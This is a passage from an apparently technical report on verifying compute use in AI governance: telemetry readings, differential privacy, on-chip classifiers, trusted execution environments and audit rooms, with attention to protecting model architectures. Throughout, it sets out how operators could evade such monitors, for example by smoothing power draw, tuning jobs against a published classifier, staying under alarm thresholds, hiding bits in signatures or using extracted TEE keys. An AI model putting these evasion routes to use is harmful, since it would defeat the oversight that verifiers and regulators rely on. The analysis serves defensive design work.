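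SB 53 also requires developers to justify redactions, but a developer that redacts its safety framework initially withholds the text from the state as well as the public. A telemetry law could give developers strong protection against publication without letting them withhold readings from the verifier. The verifier would then have to justify each kind of reading it collected, as Article 78 requires in the EU.

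Deciding how long the verifier should keep the readings is harder. Ten years is far too long for an architecture, which may lose most of its commercial value within two or three. Prompt deletion would protect the developer best, but it would also destroy evidence that would be needed if a whistleblower later reported a hidden training run, or if someone found a better way to detect one in old recordings.

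## Coarser readings, added noise and aggregation

The simplest way to protect an architecture is to give the verifier less data to store, leak or misuse. A developer who asks for coarser reporting could mean any of four operations, each of which removes different information.

| Operation | What it removes | What can still reveal the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling less often | Events shorter than the gap between readings | Steady levels and running totals |
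| Reporting fewer signals | Comparisons between signals, such as memory in use and memory traffic | Whatever the remaining signals show |
| Summarizing over time | The order and length of events | Totals and typical values, especially if listed for each kernel |
| Pooling over chips or operators | Differences between the pooled members | Features they share, or those of a member that dominates the total |

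### Sampling less often

A facility power meter can be too slow to reveal a model's layers but still fast enough to detect training. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector needed at least about two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it caught only 33% of training runs in a five-minute recording, and with one-second averages it caught 32%.

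Layers go by much faster than that. The 32-layer model in the earlier training example completes 305 layers a second in the forward pass and 152 in the backward pass. Averaging over *τ* seconds shrinks a swing that repeats *f* times a second to the fraction

|sin(π*fτ*) / (π*fτ*)|

of its original size. A half-second average therefore keeps 64% of a swing that repeats once a second, the typical rhythm of training, but at most 0.4% of one that repeats 152 times a second. The training rhythm still depends partly on the size of the model, but the meter no longer shows individual layers. This is a far deeper cut than the one Gargiulo and Kulp tested, which cost their classifier two percentage points of accuracy and still left 38,000 readings a second.

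Averaging readings protects better than skipping some of them, because skipping can shift a fast rhythm to a lower frequency without removing it. For example, a meter that takes an instantaneous reading twice a second records a swing that repeats 1.4 times a second as one that repeats 0.6 times a second. Kimpson and colleagues' detector still detected training from such shifted rhythms, and a steady rhythm from a model's layers could survive in the same way.

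Slow sampling does nothing to hide steady levels, such as memory in use, or running totals, such as bytes sent.

### Totals without order

*InferNet* provides the main evidence that removing the order of events is not enough. Anwar and colleagues profiled networks with an older NVIDIA tool, in a mode that discards the sequence of kernels. For each kind of kernel, the tool reports the number of calls and the total, average, shortest and longest times. It also summarizes clock speeds, temperature, power and fan speed over the whole run.

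The researchers collected 20 profiles of each network, each covering ten inferences on a blank input, and trained seven types of classifier on them. They used 60 networks written in PyTorch and 30 in TensorFlow, and report 100% accuracy across all 90. Twenty-four designs appear in both groups, so fewer than 90 are distinct. Most are image-recognition networks, and ten are language models such as GPT-2 and BERT.

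Their most detailed results cover the 60 PyTorch networks, for which a random guess would be right less than 2% of the time.

| Data given to the classifier | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything in the profile (849 statistics) | 100% |
| Counts and times for each GPU kernel | 100% |
| Counts and times for each type of call to NVIDIA's software | 100% |
| Clock speeds, temperature, power and fan speed | 61.3% |
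| Which kernels and events occurred, without counts or times | 57.4% |

Several classifiers remained about 100% accurate with only three statistics: the total and average time in one matrix-multiplication kernel, and the total time in a kernel that combines partial results. Most needed only one training profile per architecture. Replacing a network's final layer did not hide its architecture, and neither did setting half its weights to zero, which leaves the matrices the same size.

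Classifiers were sometimes more accurate with fewer signals. On networks with a new final layer, one classifier's accuracy rose from 59% with 450 kernel statistics to 100% with only the best 25. Limiting the number of signals available therefore protects little unless the informative ones are withheld.

The example profile of the language model RoBERTa shows why the order of kernels matters so little. Over ten passes, one multiplication kernel ran 240 times and another 720 times, or 24 and 72 times per pass. This version of RoBERTa has 24 layers. An observer who knew the number of passes could infer the depth from these counts, and the average times would help estimate the width. Anwar and colleagues did not try this. Their test was closed-set, so it shows that the totals identify known networks, but the RoBERTa counts suggest that totals could also help describe an unknown one.

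The classifiers did much worse on hardware or software they hadn't been trained on. When Anwar and colleagues trained them on a Quadro RTX 8000 and tested them on a Tesla T4, the best one was right 71% of the time. With the GPUs swapped, the best result was 75%. The two GPUs belong to the same generation, so accuracy might fall further between generations. When the classifiers were trained on PyTorch and tested on TensorFlow, or the reverse, the best results were 58% and 64%. The two frameworks use largely different kernels.

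InferNet succeeded because it had counts and times for each named kernel. A list of the kernels that ran, without times, was much less informative. Clock, temperature, power and fan readings alone did only slightly better than that list, and Anwar and colleagues suspect that part of the 61.3% from those readings reflects conditions on the test machine rather than the networks. The result is therefore a strong argument against reporting per-kernel totals, but not against reporting a daily energy total, which merges every kernel, layer and job into one number. That total can indicate how much work the chips did, but it cannot by itself separate a model's width from its depth.

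Anwar and colleagues suggest that profiling tools could round their times and counts. They did not test how much rounding would protect a model.

### Adding noise to the report

Another option is to add random noise to each report, and differential privacy is the standard way to measure how much protection this gives. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. The definition compares two sets of data, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in one member's contribution. A reporting method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible reports,

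Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

When ε is small, any report is almost equally likely whatever that member's data were, so a reader can infer very little about the member. At ε = 0.1, for example, changing the member's data can make a report at most about 10.5% more likely. The guarantee holds even if the reader already knows everyone else's data.

For a numerical report, the usual method is the Laplace mechanism. Whoever prepares the report first works out its sensitivity Δ, the most that one member could change the true number. They then add noise from the Laplace distribution, in which a value *x* has probability density

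exp(−|*x*|/*b*) / (2*b*), with *b* = Δ/ε

The average size of the error is *b*.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that draw up to 700 watts each, and it reports their total power averaged over each hour. If each chip counts as one member, Δ is 700 watts, and at ε = 0.1 the average error is 7 kilowatts, only 0.1% of the 7 megawatts the chips can draw.

The developer, however, wants to hide a model rather than the activity of one chip. If a training run uses 9,000 chips and the whole run counts as one member, Δ rises to 6.3 megawatts and the average error to 63 megawatts. That error is nine times the site's maximum power, which would make the report useless.

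Even the weaker protection for a single chip wears out as reports accumulate. Under basic composition, the rule for combining differentially private reports, their values of ε add up. Hourly reports over a 90-day training run make 24 × 90 = 2,160 reports, so the total is

2,160 × 0.1 = 216

The guarantee then allows a sequence of reports to be up to exp(216) times more likely under one set of data than under another, a factor with 94 digits. A tighter rule, which allows the guarantee to fail with a probability of one in a million, lowers the total from 216 to about 47, which is still far too high for the guarantee to be meaningful.

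This is because independent errors cancel out. In the one-chip example, averaging 2,160 reports reduces the typical error from about 9,900 watts to 213 watts, less than one busy chip draws. Someone who knew what the other 9,999 chips were doing could tell whether the last one had been working. Kimpson and colleagues leave random meter noise out of their calculation of hidden computing because it averages out over a long recording.

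Reporting less often keeps ε from accumulating. One energy total for the whole 90 days, with noise at ε = 0.1, would also have an average error of 0.1% of the maximum, but the total ε would be 0.1 instead of 216. The verifier would lose all information about when the chips were busy, so a single total would be better for checking a limit on yearly computing than for finding a hidden training run.

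The verifier also has to trust whoever adds the noise, because an operator who added it could choose a convenient value and claim it was random.

### Whom the pooling hides

Pooling readings across operators protects each operator by hiding its readings among the others'. This suits a government that wants to know how much computing a country's AI industry uses, but a verifier usually needs to know whether one particular operator broke a rule.

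Suppose a treaty limits each of five developers to 10²⁶ operations a year, and they report only their combined total. A total below 10²⁶ would prove that all five had complied, and a total above 5 × 10²⁶ would prove that at least one had not. A total of 3 × 10²⁶ would not show whether any had broken the limit, because all five might have used equal amounts or one might have used almost all of it.

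Small pools do not protect their members well either. In a pool of two developers, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. When a developer joins an existing pool, others may be able to estimate its computing use from the change in the total. There are few leading developers, so a pool of them would be small.

Differential privacy limits verification by an amount that can be calculated. If it hides an operator's entire workload, any given report can be at most exp(ε) times as likely to come from a site that trained in secret as from one that did not. The detection rate of any test based on the report is then at most exp(ε) times its false-alarm rate. At ε = 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the verifier would catch at most 1.1% of violations. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate would require an ε of at least 4.5, which allows some reports to be 90 times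 as likely in one case as in the other.

A narrower guarantee could hide which model an operator is training but not the fact that training is taking place. The noise would still have to mask the largest difference between the models it was meant to hide. That could be the difference in power or traffic between a model with a billion weights and one with a trillion.

Pooling within one operator avoids the conflict because the verifier still knows whose figure it is. It also hides some engineering secrets. Alibaba Cloud's method for working out how a customer has divided a model compares the traffic through individual network cards, so it would not work on a site total. But the training rhythm can still be detectable after pooling. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulated data centre, one main job drew 90% of the peak power and eight smaller jobs shared the rest, and the detector still caught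 at least 96% of training runs.

When one job dominates, the pooled total mostly reflects that job and can reveal the size of its model. In the earlier example, a model with 400 billion weights is held in eight copies on 512 chips. Each chip sends 21.9 GB of gradients per step, so all 512 send 11.2 terabytes. This total equals 2 × (8 − 1) × 800 GB, where 800 GB is the size of one full set of gradients at two bytes per weight. If other traffic were small, an observer who knew the number of copies and could count the steps could therefore recover the model's size from the pooled figure, without knowing how many chips held each copy.

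### Anonymous profiles for chip designers

Chip makers also want to know how customers use their products, and they do not need to know which customer sent each reading. McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, designed a system that collects GPU performance data on this basis. It works as follows:

1. The chip designer publishes an encryption key and keeps the matching decryption key. Users choose whether to take part.
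2. Software on the user's machine records a sequence of 10,000 kernels and turns it into a fingerprint. Similar sequences produce similar fingerprints, so the system can group readings from the same application without knowing its name.
3. The software reads the performance counters for one kernel in 10,000. After 10,000 samples, it sorts the values into a histogram with 128 bins.
4. It encrypts each bin and sends the result through Tor, a network that conceals the sender's internet address. It opens a new route for each histogram, so that nobody can link two submissions from the same user.
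5. A separate organization runs a server that combines histograms with matching fingerprints. It uses Paillier encryption, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum of the originals. The server can therefore add up the bins without reading them.
6. Once a day, the server sends the combined histograms to the chip designer, who decrypts them.

The system adds little overhead. Sampling one kernel in 10,000 slowed 154 test programs by 0.045% on average, compared with 7.55% for one in 1,000. Encrypting a histogram took less than half a second and happened about once every 50 minutes. McDougall and colleagues calculate that one server costing about $5,500 a year could handle 100,000 GPUs, or about 6 cents per GPU. They simulated a deployment of that size and checked the simulation on 32 real GPUs.

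Such sparse sampling barely reduces the detail in the final histogram. On 32 GPUs, sampled histograms of memory bandwidth differed from complete ones by an average of 1.12% per bin. A verifier willing to wait could therefore still collect per-kernel statistics, even though the slowdown makes continuous per-kernel monitoring impractical.

The histograms also retain much of what distinguishes one model from another. McDougall and colleagues recorded how busy the tensor cores and memory were while Llama-3-405B answered requests. Average tensor-core activity was 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, which on its own would suggest a lightly used chip. A histogram of both readings together separated prefill (tensor-core activity around 0.60, memory activity around 0.22) from decode (0.063 and 0.49).

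The histogram discarded information about individual requests. The recording contained three prefill periods, of 3.7, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds, but a single period of 4.1 seconds would have produced the same histogram. A histogram may therefore protect a developer's customers better than it protects the model. Across eight language models, typical tensor-core activity in prefill ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. These differences disappeared only when McDougall and colleagues pooled all eight models, and even then the two phases remained visible.

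Penrose keeps a separate histogram for each model so that chip designers can compare them. If many people run the same public model, its histogram reveals little about any one of them. But a private model may have only one operator, and then the combined histogram describes that operator's model alone. The designer would see only an anonymous fingerprint, but might guess the owner if few companies ran anything on that scale. McDougall and colleagues cite closed systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini as examples of software that chip designers cannot currently study.

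They considered differential privacy but rejected it because, in their experiments, the noise made the detailed histograms much less useful. They rely instead on encryption, Tor and the assumption that the server's owner and the chip designer do not collude. If the two did collude, they could decrypt individual histograms, though Tor would still hide who sent them.

Anonymous, voluntary reporting works for product research but would defeat enforcement. A chip designer can tolerate missing users because a large sample still shows how people use the chips, whereas a developer with something to hide would not volunteer. Even if an anonymous histogram showed signs of prohibited training, the verifier would not know which site to inspect. Penrose also depends on popular applications that run on many GPUs, and a secret training run may be the only one of its kind.

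Aggregate studies and verification also differ in how much false data they can tolerate. Penrose assumes that participants follow the protocol, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could submit invented histograms. A few false histograms would hardly affect a study of 100,000 GPUs, but a verifier needs each report to be genuine, and checking that usually requires knowing which machine produced it.

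### Smoothing the computation itself

Operators can also change the power draw before anyone measures it, by altering the computation or its power supply. This protects the model from thieves who pick up its emissions with antennas as well as from people who receive the official readings, but the verifier can't tell what the original signal was. If a trusted device adds noise to the report instead, the true reading still exists and the verifier knows how large the error is likely to be.

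Data centres already smooth their power draw for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The training cycle can make a large site's power swing by many megawatts, which can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. According to *EasyRider* (2026), authorities have refused some new data centres because of this risk.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes one solution from the operator of a large training cluster. A small program runs pointless calculations on each accelerator's tensor cores whenever the real job leaves them idle. It can draw up to 800 watts per accelerator, and it backs off when its own instructions slow down, a sign that the real job needs the hardware. On a region-scale cluster, it removed the visible training pulses and slowed the job by less than 3%.

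That adds far less overhead than the training schedule changes Kimpson and colleagues assessed, although the dummy work also wastes electricity. Nobody has tested whether their detector could still find a faint rhythm in the smoothed power draw.

This kind of smoothing may hide training better than it hides the model's architecture. The dummy calculations use numbers stored inside the processor rather than in main memory, so they would leave readings of memory traffic largely unchanged. Someone could still look for the model's layers in those readings. But a verifier with only a power meter might no longer be able to tell that the chips were training.

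Other methods leave each job's calculations unchanged. In *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026) delay the start of separate training jobs by about two seconds on average so that some jobs' peaks coincide with others' dips. They calculate that this reduces mean-square power fluctuations between 0.2 and 2 hertz by 74%. That range includes all the frequencies Kimpson and colleagues search for signs of training. Swings would still be about half their original size, and the method would help less at a site with one dominant job.

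*EasyRider* describes a power supply for each rack that spreads millisecond-scale changes in power draw over 30 seconds or more, without changes to the software or the model. A meter outside the rack would record a much flatter signal, whatever its sampling rate.

A verifier could not treat smooth power draw as evidence of cheating, because an honest operator may need it to get a grid connection. Banning the smoothing equipment would be impractical where the grid requires it. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the energy store and the accelerators, or measuring the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training cycle. If the store is inside the rack, as with *EasyRider*, the verifier has to measure closer to the chips. Each reading would then cover fewer chips and could reveal more about the model, unless the meter averaged the readings before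 anyone saw them.

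## Classifying on the chip and reporting only the result

Coarser readings hide detail from the verifier as well as from a competitor. A device that classifies its own readings could avoid this trade-off, because the classifier can use all the detail while only its answer leaves the data centre. Arms inspectors use the same principle in information barriers, which measure something secret and show only an agreed result. The most detailed proposal for AI accelerators is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes it as a small processor in a sealed enclosure that checks what a chip is doing.

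### From reading to signed label

A monitor of this kind could work as follows:

1. The verifier and the operator agree on a classifier. The device calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. Sensors or counters inside the protected hardware take readings while the chip works.
3. Every five seconds, the device reduces the readings to a few dozen statistics, and the classifier turns these into a label: training, inference or non-AI work.
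4. The device overwrites the readings and the statistics.
5. It adds the time, a serial number and the classifier's hash to the label, and signs the message with a key that never leaves the device.
6. The operator reads the message and forwards it. The verifier checks the signature and the hash, and looks for gaps in the serial numbers.

Every message should have the same length and go out on a fixed schedule, because a variable length or delay could carry extra information.

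Deleting the readings protects the developer but also destroys evidence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that verifiers could periodically update the classifier and run it on old logs, so that someone who fools the current version might still be caught later. This requires keeping the logs, which the device could store in encrypted form while releasing only the new labels. At Kimpson's 200,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, 90 days of current readings would take up about 3 terabytes. Storing only his 25 statistics per window would reduce that to about 160 megabytes, but later classifiers could then use only those statistics. Keeping logs would also expose 90 days of data, rather than five seconds, to anyone who broke into the device.

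### Where to put the classifier

The quickest version would use processors already on the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA reportedly builds 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors into each GPU, and some of them can access everything on it, including the memory controllers. NVIDIA could add a classifier through a firmware update, and the operator would find it hard to alter signals that never leave the chip. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*), so the operator cannot simply replace the classifier. But the verifier cannot install its own either, and both sides have to trust NVIDIA, which keeps its designs secret and develops models itself.

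According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), adapting the existing counters is the cheapest way to measure computation on the chip, but also the weakest against a determined adversary. NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, and they can be accessed through firmware interfaces.

Confidential computing relies on a hardware-isolated area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE can produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software it is running. NVIDIA's version covers the GPU as well as the host's processor, so a classifier could in principle run next to the developer's job without exposing either to the data centre's staff.

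NVIDIA turns off all performance counters in the H100's confidential mode to keep attackers from using them as a side channel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats this as part of what makes such an environment confidential. The H100's developer mode leaves the counters on but disables the security protections. A verifier who wants both counters and confidentiality would need a new mode in which only the classifier can read the counters.

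An attestation may also cover too little. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that an attestation describes one protected virtual machine, and the operator could start another on the same hardware without the monitor. With 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, an operator who hid 1% of the capacity could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than four months. The hash must also cover the classifier's settings, not just its code, or someone could raise the alarm threshold without changing the hash.

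FlexHEG puts the classifier on a separate processor, which could sit on the accelerator's circuit board, plug into a spare slot or be part of the network card. A small, simple processor is easier to inspect than a GPU, and its makers could publish the design without revealing the GPU's. Inspectors could then scan randomly chosen units and compare them with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the answer that at least two give.

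If the purpose is to report past work, the enclosure around the processor and accelerator only has to show whether anyone has tampered with it. It still has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip and allow for repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Whenever a technician opened an enclosure, inspectors would have to check that nobody had altered the monitor.

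| Version | What the classifier can read | Whom both sides must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor firmware | Potentially everything on the chip | The chip's manufacturer | Needs a firmware update from the manufacturer |
| Trusted execution environment | No GPU counters in the H100's confidential mode | The makers of the CPU and GPU | Hardware is on sale, but monitoring needs a new mode |
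| FlexHEG module | Power, network traffic or memory, depending on where it sits | The module's makers, subject to inspection | Two to eight years, by Petrie and Aarne's 2025 estimates |

A flexHEG prototype already measures power at high resolution, but the complete design is much further off. Ansari says on-chip metering of computation still requires research and warns that relying on one monitoring processor creates a single point of failure.

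### What on-chip checking costs

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) estimates the overhead of checking performance counters on the chip. The system is meant to detect attackers' changes to GPU programs rather than undeclared training, but it also keeps the readings and the check on the same chip.

In the hardware version, ShadowScope+, each GPU processor cluster has eight counters for events such as instructions and cache misses. The clusters regularly send their counts to a checking unit, which adds them up and compares the totals with a trusted recording of the same kernel. If the difference is too large, the unit stops the kernel and alerts the host computer.

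The extra circuits took up 0.03% of the chip's area and raised its dynamic power, the part that depends on activity, by 0.28%. Programs ran 4.6% slower on average, with slowdowns ranging from 0.4% for a sorting program to 9.2% for CifarNet, a small image-recognition network. Most of the slowdown came from moving counts and reference recordings over connections that the programs also needed.

A 4.6% loss of speed would add about four days to a 90-day training run. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% to satisfy a regulation, so ShadowScope+ would fall just within the limit if it were legally required. A training detector might slow training less, since it doesn't need to record each kernel and can take readings less often. Even a 9.2% loss is far smaller than the 13- to 54-fold slowdown from Wave's profiling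 tool.

The figures come from a simulation of the GTX 480, a gaming GPU from 2010 with 15 processor clusters, running six small programs. An H100 has 132 clusters and much heavier internal traffic, so its slowdown could be quite different. Almusaddar and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the counters. That is reasonable when the attacker is a remote user, but not when a verifier is checking an operator who owns the machine.

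### How much a label can carry

The number of possible labels limits how much information can leave the device. A choice among three labels carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits. At one label every five seconds, a device sends 1,555,200 labels in 90 days, so the limit is

1,555,200 × 1.585 ≈ 2.5 million bits

or about 300 kilobytes. With one label a day, the limit falls to 90 × 1.585, or about 143 bits. These limits apply to each device separately, so 10,000 devices reporting once a day could still send 1.4 million bits between them.

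Even 143 bits are more than enough to describe an architecture. Its main dimensions take up a few hundred bits when written as ordinary numbers, but they can be encoded in far fewer because designers choose most of them from short lists. Identifying one of the 25,600 plausible combinations of width and depth takes 15 bits. Allowing for 8 arrangements of attention heads, 32 feed-forward sizes and 64 vocabulary sizes brings the total to about 29 bits.

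Reporting only alarms does not solve the problem either. Suppose the device may raise at most one alarm a day and three in 90 days. There are 121,576 possible patterns of alarms, including no alarms, so the pattern could carry almost 17 bits, enough to encode both a model's width and its depth.

A cap on the volume of output does limit the theft of weights, which fill gigabytes or terabytes. To protect an architecture, the label also has to be independent of it. For a given kind of job, every permitted architecture should produce each label with the same probability:

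Pr(label | job, architecture) = Pr(label | job)

A classifier built in good faith can still fail this test because of its mistakes. If it mislabels 1% of windows for one model and 3% for another, it produces about 170 wrong labels a day for the first and 520 for the second. An observer who already knew the kind of job could then tell the two models apart. Before approving a classifier, the parties could run it on many architectures and check whether an observer could tell from the labels which one was running.

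Combining a day's results into one label hides most of these differences but can also hide violations. Suppose the device reports training only if more than 10% of a day's windows look like training. An operator with 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, could use just under 10% of the chips' time for hidden training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would then take about eight years, but reaching 10²⁴ would take only about a month. The 10% threshold is therefore much better suited to enforcing a high limit on computing than a low one.

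### When the verifier chooses the classifier

A verifier that can install any classifier could use its label to learn about the architecture. Suppose the verifier has narrowed the model's width to 64 candidates. It installs a classifier that returns "training" if the width is in the upper half of the list and "inference" if it is in the lower half. That leaves 32 candidates, and repeating the process on the remaining candidates identifies the width after six answers in total. With three labels available, four answers would be enough.

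The verifier could learn the width with one program instead of six versions of the classifier. The program would work out the width from the detailed readings, much as Wave checks a model's size, and encode it in six consecutive labels, which would take 30 seconds at one label every five seconds.

Such a program could also hide the message among ordinary errors. A classifier that is right 98.2% of the time, as Rahman and Tajdari's was, would make about 310 mistakes in the 17,280 labels it produces each day, and half a dozen deliberate ones would be very hard to spot. Because the output may look normal, the operator has to examine the classifier itself.

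Publishing the classifier and preventing changes to its code lets a developer check whether it tests for details of the developer's architecture. But an operator who intends to break the rules can also run the published program on its own machines and adjust a forbidden job until the program labels it as allowed. Petrie and Aarne point out that a secret classifier is harder to fool, but a developer cannot check what a secret program tests for. One compromise would be to let reviewers trusted by both sides inspect a classifier that neither side publishes, though a state might still obtain a copy.

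A fixed classifier also becomes outdated as developers change their number formats, training methods and chips. Detectors have already missed disguises that were absent from their training data. The parties will therefore need a way to update the classifier.

Petrie and Aarne propose that the device accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, so any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block a change. With five parties and four required signatures, a verifier needs three others to agree before it can install a new classifier, and any two can stop it. This protects developers from a verifier acting alone, but a developer's government and one ally could also block an update that would catch the developer cheating.

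If the chip only reports, updates can be voluntary, because each message identifies the classifier that produced it and the verifier can refuse an old version. Enforcing a new rule is harder. Petrie and Aarne describe chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a licence specifying the oldest acceptable version. A three-month licence would let an operator delay an update for up to three months. A shorter licence would reduce the delay but give the issuer more power to shut down a data centre.

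They also suggest running a language model on the device to review detailed logs, which could catch disguises that a simple classifier misses. That would make the chosen-classifier problem much worse. Reviewers can read a short program that computes 25 statistics, but they could not rule out that billions of weights contain a hidden rule linking the label to the layer width. Running the model locally keeps the logs on the device, but its answers can still reveal what the logs contain.

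### Forged readings and hidden channels

The operator must be sure the device sends only the agreed messages. The simplest safeguard is to give it no outgoing connection of its own, so the operator can inspect every message before forwarding it. Updates can arrive through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

Both sides also need to know that the program on the device matches the code they reviewed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, which always turn the same source code into exactly the same program. Each side can then compile the code and compare the results. Without this check, whichever side built the program could secretly add a function that leaks data.

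A dishonest device can hide information in a message's signature even when the message follows the agreed format. Many signature methods use a random number, so one message can have very many valid signatures. The device could keep trying random numbers until the last six bits of the signature matched the code for the particular width it wanted to reveal, out of the 64 possible. This would take about 64 attempts on average, and the result would look like any other valid signature. A method that allows only one valid signature per message closes this channel.

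The verifier has a different problem. Even a program that works correctly will sign a false label if someone feeds it false readings. Measuring inside the sealed enclosure makes the readings harder to falsify, and so does comparing several signals, because the operator would have to falsify all of them consistently. The verifier also has to trust the signing key. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify keys on a manufacturer's behalf could produce valid reports without having the chip. Under a treaty, a state might pressure a manufacturer within its borders to do this.

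Physical attacks have already broken the TEEs in current use. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, with physical access to the machine, extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's versions and could also obtain keys that undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing. An operator with such keys could run a job outside the protected area while presenting apparently valid evidence that it ran inside. The researchers used cheap equipment, and neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

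These attacks matter more for verification than for ordinary cloud computing. A cloud company can keep strangers away from its servers with guards and locked cages, but in verification, the party being checked owns the building where the chips are kept.

NVIDIA's guarantees for the H100 do not cover this situation. Petrie and Aarne say the company does not claim that its confidential computing resists sophisticated physical tampering. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, an unofficial set of technical notes, lists opening the chip's package to probe its memory as out of scope. Denial of service, in which the host refuses to run a protected job, is also out of scope. An operator could therefore stop a monitor that relied on this system from reporting without breaking any protection, so the verifier would have to treat missing labels as possible violations.

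Outsiders also cannot fully check how the system works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that only one component, the GPU kernel module, was open source, and it had to infer how some of the others worked.

Petrie and Aarne think the limited security of TEEs may still be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the monitor from its staff, any of whom might report it. A state has more people, better laboratories and more control over potential whistleblowers than a company. For a treaty, an open module with regular inspections is much more promising than current TEEs, but nobody has yet shown that a complete module works.

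### When the label is wrong

False alarms threaten secrecy because the developer may have to explain what the chip was doing. At the rate in Kimpson's test, one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 a day. Reducing that to one a month would require each GPU to go more than 800 years, on average, between false alarms.

Chips working on the same job will often trigger alarms together, so a site could combine their results before reporting. This would greatly reduce the number of alarms, but it would also make it easier to hide training on a small share of the chips.

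If the device has deleted the readings, nobody can check an alarm. The device could instead save the ten minutes of readings before each alarm, about 240 megabytes at Kimpson's sampling rate, and encrypt them so that opening them requires keys from both sides. A slower, more thorough classifier could then examine the saved readings on the device and release a second label. This would settle some cases with little further disclosure, but a truly unusual job might confuse both classifiers.

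Petrie and Aarne suggest that a developer who does not want to reveal the real job could show the verifier a simple, harmless program that triggers the same alarm. This would prove that the classifier can raise false alarms, but not that this alarm was false. A cheating developer could also search for such a program, and would have a strong reason to keep looking until it found one.

Developers with unusual architectures would probably face the most false alarms, because their work is less likely to resemble a monitor's reference recordings or the models in a classifier's training data. After a false alarm, they would have to either leave it unexplained or reveal the part of the design they most want to keep secret. A hostile verifier could exploit this by pushing for a threshold that a rival's new model is likely to cross.

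## Proofs and controlled inspection in place of raw readings

A developer facing a false alarm could submit the disputed record to a sealed set of computers that reports only whether the record matches the developer's declaration, or could prove mathematically that the two match. Either way, the verifier would get answers to specific questions instead of raw readings.

### Committing to records and re-running a few

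The operator can first commit to its records by hashing each program, saved set of weights or log and giving the verifier only the hash. If the verifier later asks to check a record, the operator cannot substitute another, because its hash would differ. A hash reveals nothing useful about a long, unpredictable file, but an architecture is short enough to guess. A verifier who knew the file's format could hash all 25,600 plausible combinations of width and depth and look for a match. The operator therefore has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

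*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring the owners and users of large clusters to declare their code, data, weights and intermediate results. The verifier would then re-run random pieces of the declared work. For training, it would start from one saved copy of the weights, repeat the declared steps and compare the result with the next saved copy. For inference, it would re-run a sample of prompts.

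The re-running would take place in a "trusted cluster" of computers that the verifier supplies and runs, so the operator cannot rig them. The operator controls every route by which data could leave the room, including cables, radio waves and the staff's storage devices. The declared code contains the whole architecture, so the developer's secrecy depends entirely on how well the room is sealed.

A successful re-run shows that the declared steps lead from one set of weights to the next, but not that the operator trained the model that way. A dishonest operator could submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data, or could join pieces of two different runs, and random checks would rarely land on the point where they meet. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring random starting weights and a random order of training data, and running tests that need little compute on every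 segment of the training run. A fixed random order does not suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes. They acknowledge that these defences are heuristics with little experimental testing.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines re-running with commitments. The design assumes two rival states that do not trust each other's chips.

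| Step | What the operator sees | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on network cables hash the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers | The traffic and the hashes | Only the hashes |
| The operator stores the traffic and lists what it contains | Everything | At most broad labels, such as "file download" |
| The verifier picks hashes at random | Which hashes the verifier picked | The same |
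| The operator sends the matching records to a sealed audit room on its own site, where computers re-run the work | Its own records | Nothing |
| The room releases a result | The result | The same result |

The verifier relies on the taps, so the operator has to make sure they send out only hashes. The operator uses an optical splitter to copy the outgoing signal and compares the copy with hashes it has calculated itself. Its equipment then re-sends the signal, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. A second splitter lets the verifier's device check that the operator did not change the hashes. In the audit room, the operator, the verifier and a third party each have a computer system they trust, and a result leaves the room only if the systems agree.

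Some information could still leak. If each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes reveals the traffic volume. On the links Cankaya prefers, which carry prompts and answers, the volume mostly shows how busy the service is. Monitoring a large training run may require taps on the links that carry gradients, and the volume of gradients can reveal how many weights a model has. The operator would have to add dummy traffic to keep the number of hashes constant.

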